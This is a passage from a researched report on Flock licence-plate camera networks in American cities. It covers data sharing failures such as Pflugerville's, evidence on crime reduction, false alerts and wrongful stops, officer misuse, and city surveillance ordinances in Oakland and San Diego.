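Stanley (2025), of the American Civil Liberties Union, objects that Flock "crosses a dangerous line" with tools that generate suspicion. Police running an ordinary search already have a reason to look for a particular car, whereas with some pattern tools the software picks out the car. Two neighbours who work the same shift could pass the same cameras together every day, so a match from convoy analysis is weak evidence unless police know something else about the second driver.

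### How readings become a travel history

Round Rock, near Austin, has 43 Flock cameras, which recorded more than 676,000 vehicles in a month, according to KUT News' *Austin-area cities are abandoning their Flock cameras* (2026). That is about 520 per camera per day, which is low for a main road and far below the average of about 5,600 readings implied by Flock's national totals. The Round Rock figure probably counts each vehicle once, however often it passed. At the national average rate, the city's cameras would have made about 7.2 million readings that month, or roughly 11 for each vehicle.

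A resident who drives past four of the 43 cameras on her way to work and the same four on her way home would be recorded eight times each working day, much more often than someone passing through.

| Records kept for | Working days | Readings of her car | Where this period applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5 | 40 | Flock's default for new police customers |
| 30 days | 22 | 176 | Pflugerville's Flock cameras |
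| 5 years | 1,200 | 9,600 | Pflugerville's Axon and Motorola systems |

An officer who enters a driver's plate number can see the camera readings in order. One reading reveals very little, but a series shows when the driver usually leaves and returns, and makes exceptions to that routine stand out. The first and last cameras of the day suggest which part of town the driver lives in, and an extra reading every Thursday evening might point to a church, a clinic or a friend's house.

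Plate readers give an incomplete history of a car's movements. They do not record where it stopped, and a driver who keeps to side streets may be recorded only rarely. Mobile phone location data can be much more precise. According to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*, Flock says its systems "cannot" be used to "track people or vehicles over time". No camera follows a car continuously, but a series of dated readings still shows where it has been over days or weeks.

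### Local, state-wide and national searches

Flock's customers decide how widely to share their records. According to Flock Safety, a police department can keep its records to itself or share them with chosen departments, with every agency within a set distance, or statewide. It can also join National Lookup, which lets members search one another's cameras across the country. Departments have a strong reason to join, because sharing their own cameras gives them access to thousands of others.

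National Lookup accepts only complete plate numbers. The searches do not require a warrant, and some police searches cover more than 7,000 camera networks, according to KPRC's *Flock license plate cameras are surging in Texas* (2026). Flock has turned off National Lookup in California, where the law forbids sharing records with agencies in other states.

The Texas Tribune analysed about 615,000 searches of the Texas state police network in June 2026. Agencies outside Texas made 48 per cent of them. The top out-of-state user, the sheriff's office in Coweta County, Georgia, made 6,700 searches, all nationwide. A corporal there said investigators search nationwide when they don't know enough to narrow the area.

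More than 2,800 agencies without a signed agreement had searched the network, although the state police had told the newspaper in July that only agencies with agreements, 206 in all, could see their data. The state police then said that agencies without agreements could look up only full plate numbers, and promised to end that access too.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) regularly searched more than 80,000 Flock cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More Than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*, and one police department said it did not know it was sharing data with the agency. Flock paused its federal trials and now excludes federal agencies from state-wide and national sharing. Local officers can still run searches for federal agents, as some had already done for Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

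### What a search log contains

Flock logs every search with the user's name, the date and time, the stated purpose, and the plate or other details the officer entered. A department can obtain one log of its own officers' searches and another of all searches that included its cameras. By the end of 2026, police customers will also have to enter a case code when they search. Officers will be able to skip the code in an emergency, but an administrator will then have to review the search.

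The logs make it possible to check how officers use the system, but the reason listed for each search is only what the officer entered. Officers entered "traffic infractions" as the reason for more than 58,000 of the Texas searches in June. To check whether a search was justified, someone would have to compare it with a case file, often held by a police force in another state.

One state-wide or national search adds an entry to the log of every camera network it covers, even if the car has never been there, so a city's total does not show how many cars there interested outside officers. *Data update*, published by the campaign site HaveIBeenFlocked, lists 1.49 million searches of the cameras in Kyle, a city south of Austin, between 1 January and 19 March 2026. The city's own police made 0.19 per cent of them.

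### The Pflugerville case

Pflugerville, a city of about 68,000 people near Austin, had used Flock cameras since 2020. In August 2026 it was negotiating a two-year extension when a resident, Sam Aly, obtained its search logs through a public records request. They showed that 459 outside agencies made nearly 1.6 million searches that included the city's cameras between 16 February and 15 August. The city's own police made 5,078 in the same period, according to Tech Brew's *How 1 town's Flock data reached 459 agencies*.

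The city had authorised only 83 agencies. Its public page on Flock's website listed 78, all in Texas. Council member Jonathan Coffman said the city manager had told him that staff had set the system to block state-wide and national sharing. "Our settings said one thing. The system appears to be doing something else", he wrote, as quoted in Fox 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas*.

A city spokesperson said Flock told the police that a bug had allowed Pflugerville's records to appear in national searches. Flock's monthly reports to the department showed only searches by the department's own officers and authorised agencies, so the police could not have found the problem there. In a February letter to California police, Flock Safety (2026) had described each instance of sharing as "fully visible at all times" to the agencies concerned.

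The total probably overstates how much outside officers learned about Pflugerville's drivers, because most searches for a given plate would have found nothing there. But the failure of the city's controls matters more than the number of searches. The council had rules on who could see the records, but it could not reliably tell from its staff's settings or Flock's reports whether the system followed them.

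The city manager ordered staff to cover the cameras, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract. Axios' *Behind Austin's Flock blowback* (2026) quoted Mayor Doug Weiss as saying, "we can't engage with organizations we can't trust". Police chief Willie Richards still called plate readers a valuable tool but said he had lost confidence in the vendor.

In January 2026 police in Mountain View, California, found that agencies across the state had been able to search 29 of their 30 cameras without their approval. Pflugerville made a similar discovery later. Mountain View called the access "a system failure on Flock Safety's part". Berkeley's police oversight board reported that agencies in California had made about 600,000 unauthorised searches (Berkeley PAB, 2026).

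Pflugerville's records would have left the city even if its settings had been perfect. Its police department's written procedures state that it also uploads plate-reader data to the state police, which has its own network and sharing agreements.

### Cameras owned by shops and residents' associations

Private customers also buy Flock cameras. In Austin, these customers include shopping centres, residents' associations and shops such as Home Depot. Each owner decides whether to share its records with the police. Sharing is one-way, so a shop cannot search police cameras or run state-wide or national searches.

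After a city cancels its police contract, residents may still pass the same company's cameras. Austin ended its contract in June 2025, but private cameras still operate there, as do state police cameras on state roads. After a shooting spree in 2026, Austin's police found the suspects with help from Flock cameras in neighbouring Manor.

Police can search a private camera's records only if the owner shares them and the police have access. Corpus Christi's police say they neither use Flock nor receive data from the private Flock cameras in the city, according to the City of Corpus Christi's *Corpus Christi Police Department Clarifies Use of Automated License Plate Recognition Systems*. They use Vigilant, which Motorola Solutions owns.

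Flock's seven-day default retention period does not apply to private customers, who keep the terms in their own accounts, according to Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026). A resident who wants to know how long a car park keeps records of her visits would have to ask the car park's owner.

### How Axon and Motorola differ

Flock's plate readers are mostly fixed at the roadside, so they photograph the same stretch of road all day. Axon, best known for Tasers and police body cameras, builds plate readers into the dashboard cameras of patrol cars. These record vehicles wherever officers drive, so their coverage is wider but less regular. The commuter in Round Rock would pass a patrol car far less often than a fixed camera, so five years of Axon records would contain far fewer than 9,600 readings of her car.

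In Pflugerville, Motorola's Vigilant stores plate records in a database called LEARN, which sends hot lists to computers in patrol cars. Motorola also owns Digital Recognition Network, which collects plate readings from cameras on private vehicles, including those of car repossession firms.

A city's rules can matter more than its choice of vendor, and replacing Flock does not necessarily mean keeping less data. Pflugerville's vote in August ended only its Flock contract. The city's procedures set a five-year retention period for both Axon and Vigilant, about 60 times longer than for Flock. Denver dropped Flock in February 2026 and turned to Axon, but with new rules on retention and on sharing with federal authorities, as Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* reported.

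### Video hubs, faces, doorbells and drones

Police increasingly connect plate readers to other systems through a video hub, software that shows many sources on one screen. Flock's version, FlockOS, combines public and private video, plate readings, emergency calls and police records, and works with other companies' cameras. An officer can receive a plate alert, open video from the nearest camera and follow the car across town on a map.

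Live facial recognition converts each passing face into a set of numbers to check it against a watch list. London's Metropolitan Police immediately deletes the facial data of people who do not match. A licence plate camera network keeps a record of every car, so it stores more about people nobody is looking for, although a face identifies a person much more directly than a plate does.

In October 2025, Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, agreed to let police request videos from its users through Flock's software, which would have added footage from residential streets. The companies cancelled the plan in February 2026, before it started, after an outcry over a Ring television advertisement.

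Flock's system lets police send a drone from its dock to the location of an emergency call or a plate-reader match, which can give officers a view of a dangerous scene before they arrive. A council that approved plate readers to find stolen cars may later find that police can also launch a drone in response to a match on the same cameras.

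## Do the cameras help solve crime, and how often do they do harm?

Fixed plate readers probably reduce car theft. The evidence that they help solve other crimes is much weaker, and a lot of it comes from Flock, which sells them. The cameras also cause harm, mostly when police stop the wrong driver or when officers use the records to track people they know.

### Preventing crime and solving it

Cameras prevent crime if they deter thieves or lead police to someone who would have stolen more cars. They help solve a crime if they show detectives who committed it or where the stolen car went. The usual measure of how often police solve crimes is the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that they close, normally by making an arrest. In 2023 American police cleared 8.2 per cent of vehicle thefts by arrest, the lowest rate for any type of offence, according to a City Journal article by the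 criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams.

The most rigorous trials are more than a decade old, and they tested plate readers mounted on patrol cars. Lum, Hibdon and colleagues (2011), in *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots*, randomly assigned 15 of 30 hot spots in two neighbouring jurisdictions to patrols with plate readers. Officers drove through each of the 15 scanning cars, then parked and scanned the traffic. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places* rates the trial as very rigorous and records no evidence of an effect on crime.

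For *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona*, Taylor and colleagues (2012) sent a special car-theft squad in Mesa to roads that thieves often used after stealing a car. The squad used plate readers on some roads and checked plates by hand on others, with the roads assigned at random. The readers found more wanted cars than the manual checks did, but they did not deter theft, according to *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers*. Drug crime did fall afterwards where the squad had used readers, according to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*.

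These trials provide little evidence about Flock's cameras, because a patrol car scans a street for minutes, while a fixed camera scans it all day. A trial with only 30 hot spots could also miss a modest effect.

### Fixed cameras and car theft

Atlantic City, New Jersey, is on a barrier island, so its police could put fixed license plate readers on every road in and out. Shjarback and Sarkos (2025), in *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader*, found that shootings, vehicle theft and property crime fell after the expansion, but overall violent crime did not. They tested for a break in the city's own trend, so the changes they found could have had other causes.

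Mourtgos and Adams had a much larger sample. They used one vendor's records of when 216 police agencies switched on their first fixed cameras, and compared vehicle theft there with vehicle theft in about 1,800 agencies of similar size. The comparison removes the effect of national trends. Vehicle thefts fell by 23 per cent across the country in 2025, according to The Gazette's *Colorado auto thefts drop 56% from 2021 levels* (2026). A town where theft fell by 20 per cent after it bought cameras that year would have done slightly worse than the country as a whole.

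In the first year, theft fell by about 11 per cent relative to the comparison agencies, or about 44 fewer thefts in a city that has 400 a year. Clearances rose by about 16 per cent, which would lift a clearance rate of 8.2 per cent to about 9.5. Police would still make no arrest in nine out of ten cases. The researchers found no clear overall improvement in the return of stolen cars, but when police did recover a car, they typically did so about six hours sooner. A camera can only help if the stolen car passes it, the plate is readable and already on a hot list, and an officer is free to respond.

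Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) argues that the paper did not show that the cameras caused the fall in theft. Ingraham's *Do Flock cameras actually reduce crime?* (2026) argues that the paper's limitations rule out firm conclusions. Ingraham works for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras.

The main difficulty is that police choose when to buy cameras, often as part of a wider campaign against car theft. Clearances began to rise a few months before the cameras came on, which suggests that such campaigns explain some of the improvement. Car theft fell more than other property crime, which could be due to the cameras or to a campaign aimed only at car thieves. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) reports that the effect was concentrated where theft had been worst, but those are also the places where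 a temporary spike is most likely to fade by itself. Flock supplied the installation records but did not pay for the research. The cameras probably caused part of the 11 per cent, but it is hard to say how much.

A Flock camera costs around $3,000 a year, according to contract documents cited in *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Forty cameras would cost a city $120,000 a year. If they prevented 44 thefts in that time, each would cost about $2,700 to prevent, or about $5,500 if a wider campaign was responsible for half of the reduction. Many cities would pay that, but the figure leaves out the loss of privacy and wrongful stops. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing*, argue that researchers can't yet judge whether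 plate readers are worth their cost, because the results depend so heavily on how a department uses them.

### Flock's figures for solved crime

Flock Safety's *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024) claims that the company's products help to solve more than 700,000 crimes a year. Flock employees did the study behind the claim, using data from 246 customers. They looked for a link between the number of cameras per officer and the share of crimes that police cleared. Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock’s ALPRs Reduce Crime… So Long As Flock Controls* criticises this method. Departments with many cameras per officer may also have more money or more detectives, so a link does not show that the cameras solved the crimes.

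Flock's press release, published by SecurityInformed, described the research as "validated by independent criminology research experts" at two universities. One of those experts, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later said, "I personally would have done things much differently." He told 404 Media that the information police departments collect was "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistics (Koebler, 2024, *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*). Michael Sierra-Arévalo, one of six criminal justice academics who criticized the study, said its conclusion "borders on ludicrous" without much clearer evidence.

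The claim that Flock helps solve 10 per cent of reported crime is also implausible. American police clear roughly one in six reported violent and property crimes, so Flock would have to help solve more than half of all the crimes that police solve, even counting those in places without its cameras.

Flock has since changed its method. For *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026), the company surveyed nearly 700 customers and estimated that its technology assisted in 20 per cent of cleared cases where police use it. This is probably a much smaller share of reported crime than the earlier estimate, even though the percentage is twice as high. If police clear one reported crime in six, 20 per cent of cleared cases is about 3 per cent of reported crime.

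The new figure is based on estimates from 307 agencies of the share of crimes they solved with Flock's help. Flock weighted the estimates by each agency's FBI crime figures, so a large city counts for more than a village. Weighting cannot correct errors in those estimates, and satisfied customers may have been more likely to reply. Cases counted as "assisted" also include those that detectives would have solved anyway. In a footnote, Flock calls its totals "directional estimates rather than audited totals".

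The survey also produced an estimate that Flock supported about 1 million investigations in 2025. CBS News' *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year* reported that Garrett Langley, the chief executive, had described these as solved crimes, which the company's own method does not support. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) reported that FBI data show no rise in clearance rates to match the camera network in Atlanta, where Flock has its headquarters. The rates might have been lower without the cameras, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the largest claims about them.

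### When a camera finds a suspect

Single cases are evidence that the cameras sometimes help, but weak evidence of how often. Langley likes to tell the story of an 11-year-old girl in Tennessee whose abductor police stopped with Flock's help. The 2026 shooting spree in Austin is a more useful example, because Austin had given up its own cameras and police found the three suspects with help from Manor's. Austin's mayor, Kirk Watson, a Democrat, said the technology could have helped police find them sooner, Axios reported.

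Police mainly argue that the cameras save time. Pat Yoes, president of the Fraternal Order of Police, told CBS News that plate readers are "extraordinarily important" when there is an immediate threat to life, such as an abduction. A recent sighting of the car probably does help a lot in the first hours. Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, who has defended Flock, keeps a website of such successes, according to City Journal's *Police Tech's PR Problem*. Such a list can't show how many of the suspects police would have caught without the cameras.

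### Why so many alerts are false

Flock has at various times claimed an accuracy of 93 to 99 per cent, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. Police in Roseville, California, checked 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 about stolen cars and cars linked to felonies, and found that the cameras had misread the plate in 1,011 of them, or 71 per cent. The cameras had also failed to flag some cars that police wanted. Carscoops (2026) reported that emails show Flock's engineers worked on the recurring errors, and that police kept the system because they valued its help in solving crimes.

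A camera can read nearly every plate correctly and still send mostly false alerts, because so few passing cars are on a hot list. If cameras make 1,000,000 readings, 100 of them of wanted cars, and detect 95 per cent of those, police get 95 true alerts. If one in 10,000 of the other readings falsely matches a hot list, police also get about 100 false alerts, so roughly half of all alerts are correct. That share changes a great deal with the assumptions.

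| Assumptions for 1,000,000 readings | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wanted cars, one false match in 10,000 | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 40 wanted cars, one false match in 10,000 | 38 | 100 | 28% |
| 100 wanted cars, one false match in 100,000 | 95 | 10 | 90% |
| As in the top row, after officers reject 95% of false alerts | 95 | 5 | 95% |

With 40 wanted cars, the result is close to Roseville's. Most misreadings do no harm, because the wrong plate number is not on a list either. If cameras misread 4 per cent of plates, a rate of one false match per 10,000 readings means only about one misreading in 400 sets off an alert.

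Flock could send fewer false alerts by requiring a closer match, but it would then miss more wanted cars. In June 2026 police in Plymouth, Minnesota, surrounded a motoring journalist and his wife in a shop car park. The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop* gives his side of the story. The hot list contained the plate "34 DTM", and the Range Rover he was test-driving had the plate "34 10 DTM", with the 10 in smaller characters. Flock said police want alerts on partial matches because a witness may remember only part of a plate (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*). The company said it trains officers to compare the two plates themselves.

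An officer's check therefore matters more than the camera's accuracy. In the example, officers who reject 95 of the 100 false alerts raise the share of remaining alerts that are correct from 49 to 95 per cent. If they rejected only half of the false alerts, about a third of the resulting stops would be of innocent drivers. Roseville's police say their checks stopped any misreading from leading to enforcement action.

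Alerts are harder to check when there are too many of them. Oakland's cameras produced more than 1.09 million alerts in 2025, about 3,000 a day, and police left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. Spending one minute on each alert would take 50 hours of officers' time every day.

Comparing plates also can't catch a mistake in the hot list itself. If police recover a stolen rental car and nobody removes it from the list, the camera reads the plate correctly, the officer confirms the match, and police stop the next customer as a suspected thief. This happened in 2018 to Brian Hofer, and officers held him and his brother at gunpoint.

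### Stopping the wrong driver

On 11 February 2026 a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread a digit on a couple's number plate. Officers ordered the couple out of their SUV at gunpoint and handcuffed them both while their six-week-old baby sat in the back. The police realised their mistake several minutes later. Comparing the plates first could have prevented it, but the officer did not notice the difference in time, Carscoops reported.

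In November 2025, police in San Diego were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. They had no plate number, so they searched Flock by description. They found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime, and arrested all three people in it. One passenger spent nearly a month in jail, according to Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). Police had treated a match on make and colour as though it identified one car, and the camera made no reading error.

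A weak match can look stronger than it is when other evidence seems to support it. In Volusia County, Florida, a woman spent 13 days in jail over a crash that killed three people. Flock had recorded her black Dodge Durango near the scene, and investigators thought its damage fitted the crash, according to The Civil Rights Lawyer's *Wrong Woman Jailed 13 Days For Triple Fatal Crash*.

The Institute for Justice's list contains 36 incidents since 2018. In its analysis of 27 of them, machine errors caused about a third, and human errors, such as entering the wrong plate, caused the rest. Officers pointed guns at innocent people in nearly two-thirds of the 27. Aurora, Colorado, paid $1.9 million after police forced a mother and her family, including a six-year-old, to lie face down on hot pavement. Their plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana, according to CBS News' *When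 license plate readers get it wrong*. Officers could have seen from the state on the plate, or from the minivan itself, that they had the wrong vehicle.

EFF, a digital rights group, argues that plate readers can make discriminatory policing worse, and notes that the drivers in two of the stops it describes were Black. The worry is reasonable, but a few publicised cases can't show whether false alerts lead to more stops of Black drivers than of white ones. To show that, police would have to publish the race of everyone they stop after an alert.

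### Officers who looked up people they knew

The Washington Post found that authorities had charged or accused at least 50 officers over unauthorised use of plate readers. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the 50 cases.

Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, according to search logs on the website Have I Been Flocked. Many of the searches took place between midnight and 4 am. When his former girlfriend pressed him in 2024, he admitted to using Flock and said he would never look again. She asked for a restraining order in August 2025, but a judge refused because she could not prove ongoing abuse. State agents arrested him that November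 for stalking, harassment and misuse of the system. He died in April 2026, before a trial.

The logs contained the evidence all along, but the officer in charge of the department was making the searches. In July 2026 prosecutors charged a Milwaukee internal-affairs detective, who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of plate readers, with misconduct over 20 searches of his own. Mourtgos and Adams write that he had entered "test" or "training" as the reason. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners who obtained the logs found that 85 per cent of searches had a one-word reason and fewer than 3 per cent had a link to a criminal case.

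Langley says that some misuse is inevitable and that the logs help police catch it. Asked onstage whether his system's use ever made him uncomfortable, he cited three cases of misuse, including one like Steffman's. He weighed them against the million investigations Flock says it supported and called this "a trade-off that I can make". In April 2026 Flock introduced a tool that flags suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one car, and police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after using it. Only about a quarter of agencies had turned it on by August, when Flock said it would become mandatory for all customers.

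David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, called the number of cases of misuse "infinitesimally small". Fifty officers out of Flock's 140,000 active users is about one in 2,800, but that counts only officers who were caught. According to Truthout's *Resistance to Flock Cameras and Police Surveillance Is Exploding*, the Institute for Justice found at least 16 officers who lost their jobs for tracking partners or other romantic interests, and most of those cases came to light because the victims complained.

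In 2013 Minnesota's legislative auditor examined searches of the state's driver records by 11,000 law enforcement users and found that more than half had made queries that suggested misuse. Suspicious queries are not proof, and plate readers may differ from driver records, but the audit suggests that one in 2,800 is a serious undercount. The number of cases also doesn't show how misuse affects each victim. A Wisconsin sheriff's deputy, whose plate a colleague had searched 16 times in one day, told the Post that she did not leave her house for a week.

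### Immigration and abortion searches

An officer who tracks a former partner breaks nearly every department's rules, but searches for immigration enforcement are lawful in some states and forbidden in others. Truthout reported that logs in Cleveland, Ohio, contained 160 immigration-related searches in about a month, after city officials had assured residents that protections would prevent them. The true number could be higher, because officers type the reasons for their searches themselves. In 2025 an audit by the Illinois secretary of state found that agencies had shared Flock data with immigration agents, which state law prohibits.

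Flock first said it had no federal contracts. In August 2025 it admitted to trials with Homeland Security Investigations and Customs and Border Protection, according to the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025). The ACLU of Maine argues that the company's denials missed the point, since immigration agents could get the data through local police who were Flock customers. The ACLU says Langley eventually accepted that officers had used Flock for immigration enforcement but did not consider this the company's problem.

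Cities have reacted differently. Denver cut off federal agencies and allowed access only to police in Colorado, where state law bars civil immigration work. A spokesperson for the mayor told The Denver Gazette that the city had "no knowledge" of anyone using its data for that purpose. In Mountain View, California, police found that a nationwide setting had given federal agencies, including the Air Force and the firearms bureau ATF, access, according to Berkeley PAB. The police chief shut down all 30 of the city's cameras on 2 February 2026.

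In the best-known abortion case, 404 Media revealed in 2025 that a Texas sheriff's office had searched 83,000 cameras across 6,809 networks for a woman it suspected of ending her pregnancy with medication, which Texas bans. The search reached Illinois and Washington, where abortion is legal. The sheriff's office denied the story, and Flock called it "misreporting" and "clickbait". According to Truthout, documents later showed that police had targeted the woman over the abortion after an allegedly abusive former partner tried to press charges. In August 2026 Langley was still telling police that the story was "entirely false", according to 404 Media.

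In Menasha, Wisconsin, an officer allegedly used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic. According to the criminal complaint, he labelled searches for her car as "welfare" checks and admitted to the searches, blaming desperation and lack of sleep. Prosecutors charged him in January 2026 with misconduct in public office, and he pleaded not guilty. A supervisor who saw only "welfare" in the log would have had little reason to question the searches.

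### Why the totals are so uncertain

No reliable national total exists for either the cameras' benefits or their harms. Many police departments do not track which cases the cameras helped to solve, so Flock uses their estimates instead. The Institute for Justice found only one place, Oak Park, Illinois, that regularly published its wrongful stops. In a typical reporting period, police in Oak Park let the driver go because of data problems in at least a third of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert. Oak Park's oversight board concluded in 2025 that the cameras had played no meaningful part in any investigation since 2022.

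The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 200 incidents of abuse and error involving licence plate readers, mostly drawn from news reports and court records. Jarrett's *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (2026) reports that an earlier count of 170 included 57 from Georgia. Georgia is Flock's home state and treats misuse of plate readers as a serious misdemeanour, so its high number may reflect more cameras and more prosecutions.

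Langley's trade-off therefore compares a broad estimate with an incomplete count. The million investigations are an estimate across all Flock customers and include cases that police might have solved without a camera. The known abuses and wrongful stops are only those that a victim, reporter or auditor happened to uncover. Roseville learned its error rate by reviewing two years of its own alerts, and other police departments could do the same.

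## How do cities approve, check and cancel camera systems?

Roseville's police checked two years of their own alerts, but few American cities require such a check. Few require their council to approve a camera network as surveillance either, so councils often vote only when the purchase is large enough to need their consent. Laws in Oakland, San Diego and some other cities require a public vote on each surveillance system and a yearly report on how police use it.

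### How cameras arrive without a vote

About ten years ago San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights, proposed by the city's Sustainability Department, that would collect data on traffic and available parking spaces. Police took more than a year to realise that 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. Officers began using the footage in 2018, residents asked who else could see it, and in 2020 the city switched the system off. This account comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by PANA, an immigrant group that opposed the cameras.

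Whether a council reviews a purchase often depends on its price. Many cities let an official sign contracts below a set amount without a council vote. If the limit is $50,000, a police chief could put up 16 Flock cameras for a year at about $3,000 each. A free trial never reaches the limit. Denver's council voted unanimously in May 2025 against extending the city's Flock contract, but Mayor Mike Johnston later kept the cameras running under a free extension that needed no vote.

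A city council may vote on a grant for cameras, but the vote is about whether to accept the money. Refusing a state grant for fighting car theft is hard when the next town will take it. Once the grant runs out, the city must either pay for a system its officers have come to rely on or give it up.

Private buyers don't need council approval. Before Oakland's council voted on its own Flock contract in December 2025, the state highway patrol and neighbourhood groups already ran Flock cameras in the city. The vote allowed Oakland to bring those cameras into its own system, according to KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*.

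### What a surveillance ordinance requires

In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) began campaigning for elected officials to make these decisions. Its model law, Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), requires a police department to get the council's approval in public before it seeks money for surveillance technology, buys it or uses it. More than 20 cities and counties have passed a version. Oakland did so in 2018, joining Davis, Berkeley and Santa Clara County, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies*.

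The steps below come from Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) and from San Diego's law, as set out in the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026).

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Departments list the surveillance technology they already have |
| Community meeting | In San Diego, staff hold at least one for each council district where the technology will operate |
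| Impact report | Staff describe the technology, its cost, its effect on civil liberties and the alternatives |
| Use policy | Staff write rules on searches, retention, sharing, training and audits |
| Board review | An advisory board recommends approval, changes or rejection, usually within 90 days |
| Council vote | Members approve, amend or refuse in public |
| Yearly report | Staff report on use, sharing, complaints, breaches, results and cost |
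| Right to sue | Residents can ask a court to enforce the law |

In the impact report, the department makes its case for the technology. In Oakland, the report must cover any known failures or abuses in other cities and the alternatives staff considered. The use policy sets legally enforceable rules. For plate readers, it might allow searches only with a case number, require records to be deleted after 30 days and bar federal agencies from access.

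San Diego's council must then decide that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the technology will safeguard civil rights, and that no cheaper and less intrusive alternative would work as well. These are matters of judgement, so a majority that wants cameras can usually conclude that the cameras meet all three conditions.

Some of the rules prevent officials from bypassing a vote. Oakland's staff must notify the city's advisory commission before they apply for a grant. San Diego's council must approve donated equipment and anything else the city acquires free, which should include a vendor's trial. It must also approve any purpose that the use policy leaves out, so police could not now start using a traffic sensor for investigations without a vote. Both cities allow unapproved technology in an emergency.

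San Diego's yearly report must list software updates and changes to settings, including those the vendor made. The board's guide also tells auditors to test whether the vendor has applied the settings the department agreed to. Pflugerville needed a check like that, but its settings looked correct, so someone would have had to test them by trying a search from an outside agency's account.

A right to sue lets people enforce the law when the city ignores it. Under San Diego's draft, a successful plaintiff would receive at least $1,000, or $100 for each day of the violation if that came to more, plus legal costs, according to the San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst's *Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022). A year-long violation would therefore cost the city $36,500 in damages. Legal fees can easily exceed that, and some local governments limit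 how much they must repay. Santa Clara County pays at most $100 an hour, up to a total of $7,500. San Diego's council voted 5–4 to add its own cap and to exempt police officers on federal task forces, Voice of San Diego reported.

### Oakland's commission can advise but not refuse

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission reviews each proposal, and the city council decides. The council banned the city's use of face recognition in 2019, and in 2021 it extended the ban to other kinds of biometric surveillance and to predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it).

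The commission can judge only what the police show it, and its advice is of little use without the relevant documents. Brian Hofer had served on the commission since it began, and officers had held him at gunpoint in 2018 because of an error in a hot list. He went further than most commissioners would and sued the city for documents he had requested two years earlier. He alleged that police and the city attorney had "obstructed" the commission's work, according to The Oaklandside (2021), and asked the court to make police destroy plate records more than six months old.

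The two sides have sometimes agreed. In the City of Oakland's *Sheng Thao works with Chief, Privacy Commission, and Council to Pass ALPR*, LeRonne Armstrong, then police chief, called a compromise policy on plate readers "a balanced agreement", and Hofer thanked the council members involved.

The commission voted 4–2 in October 2025 against the police proposal to expand the Flock network, and the council's public safety committee then split 2–2, Piedmont Exedra reported. The full council approved the expansion 7–1 in December. The two-year, $2.25 million contract covered 290 plate readers and 40 new cameras that can turn and zoom, and it allowed police to connect privately owned cameras to the system, according to Local News Matters.

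Eight months later nobody had signed the contract. A local journalist who publishes as the Oakland Observer explained in *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026) that the council's vote only authorises officials to sign. He suspects that the plate readers are running under an older agreement with the highway patrol. The extra cameras, which police had told the council were necessary, have not gone up. Residents could not tell from the public vote on the purchase which agreement governed the cameras on their streets.

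The ordinance did give them figures that most cities never publish. Police reported about 638 million plate readings in 2025, about 6,000 per camera per day. There were 1.09 million alerts that year, so about one reading in 585 matched a hot list. Police had also let dozens of other agencies look at the records.

Reports can arrive late, and some contain little information. A police report on how the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter performed in 2024 is dated 7 August 2025 and was still in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026) papers the following February. The commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June includes a yearly report on video transmitters that police did not use at all in 2025.

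### San Diego passed a strict law and then loosened it

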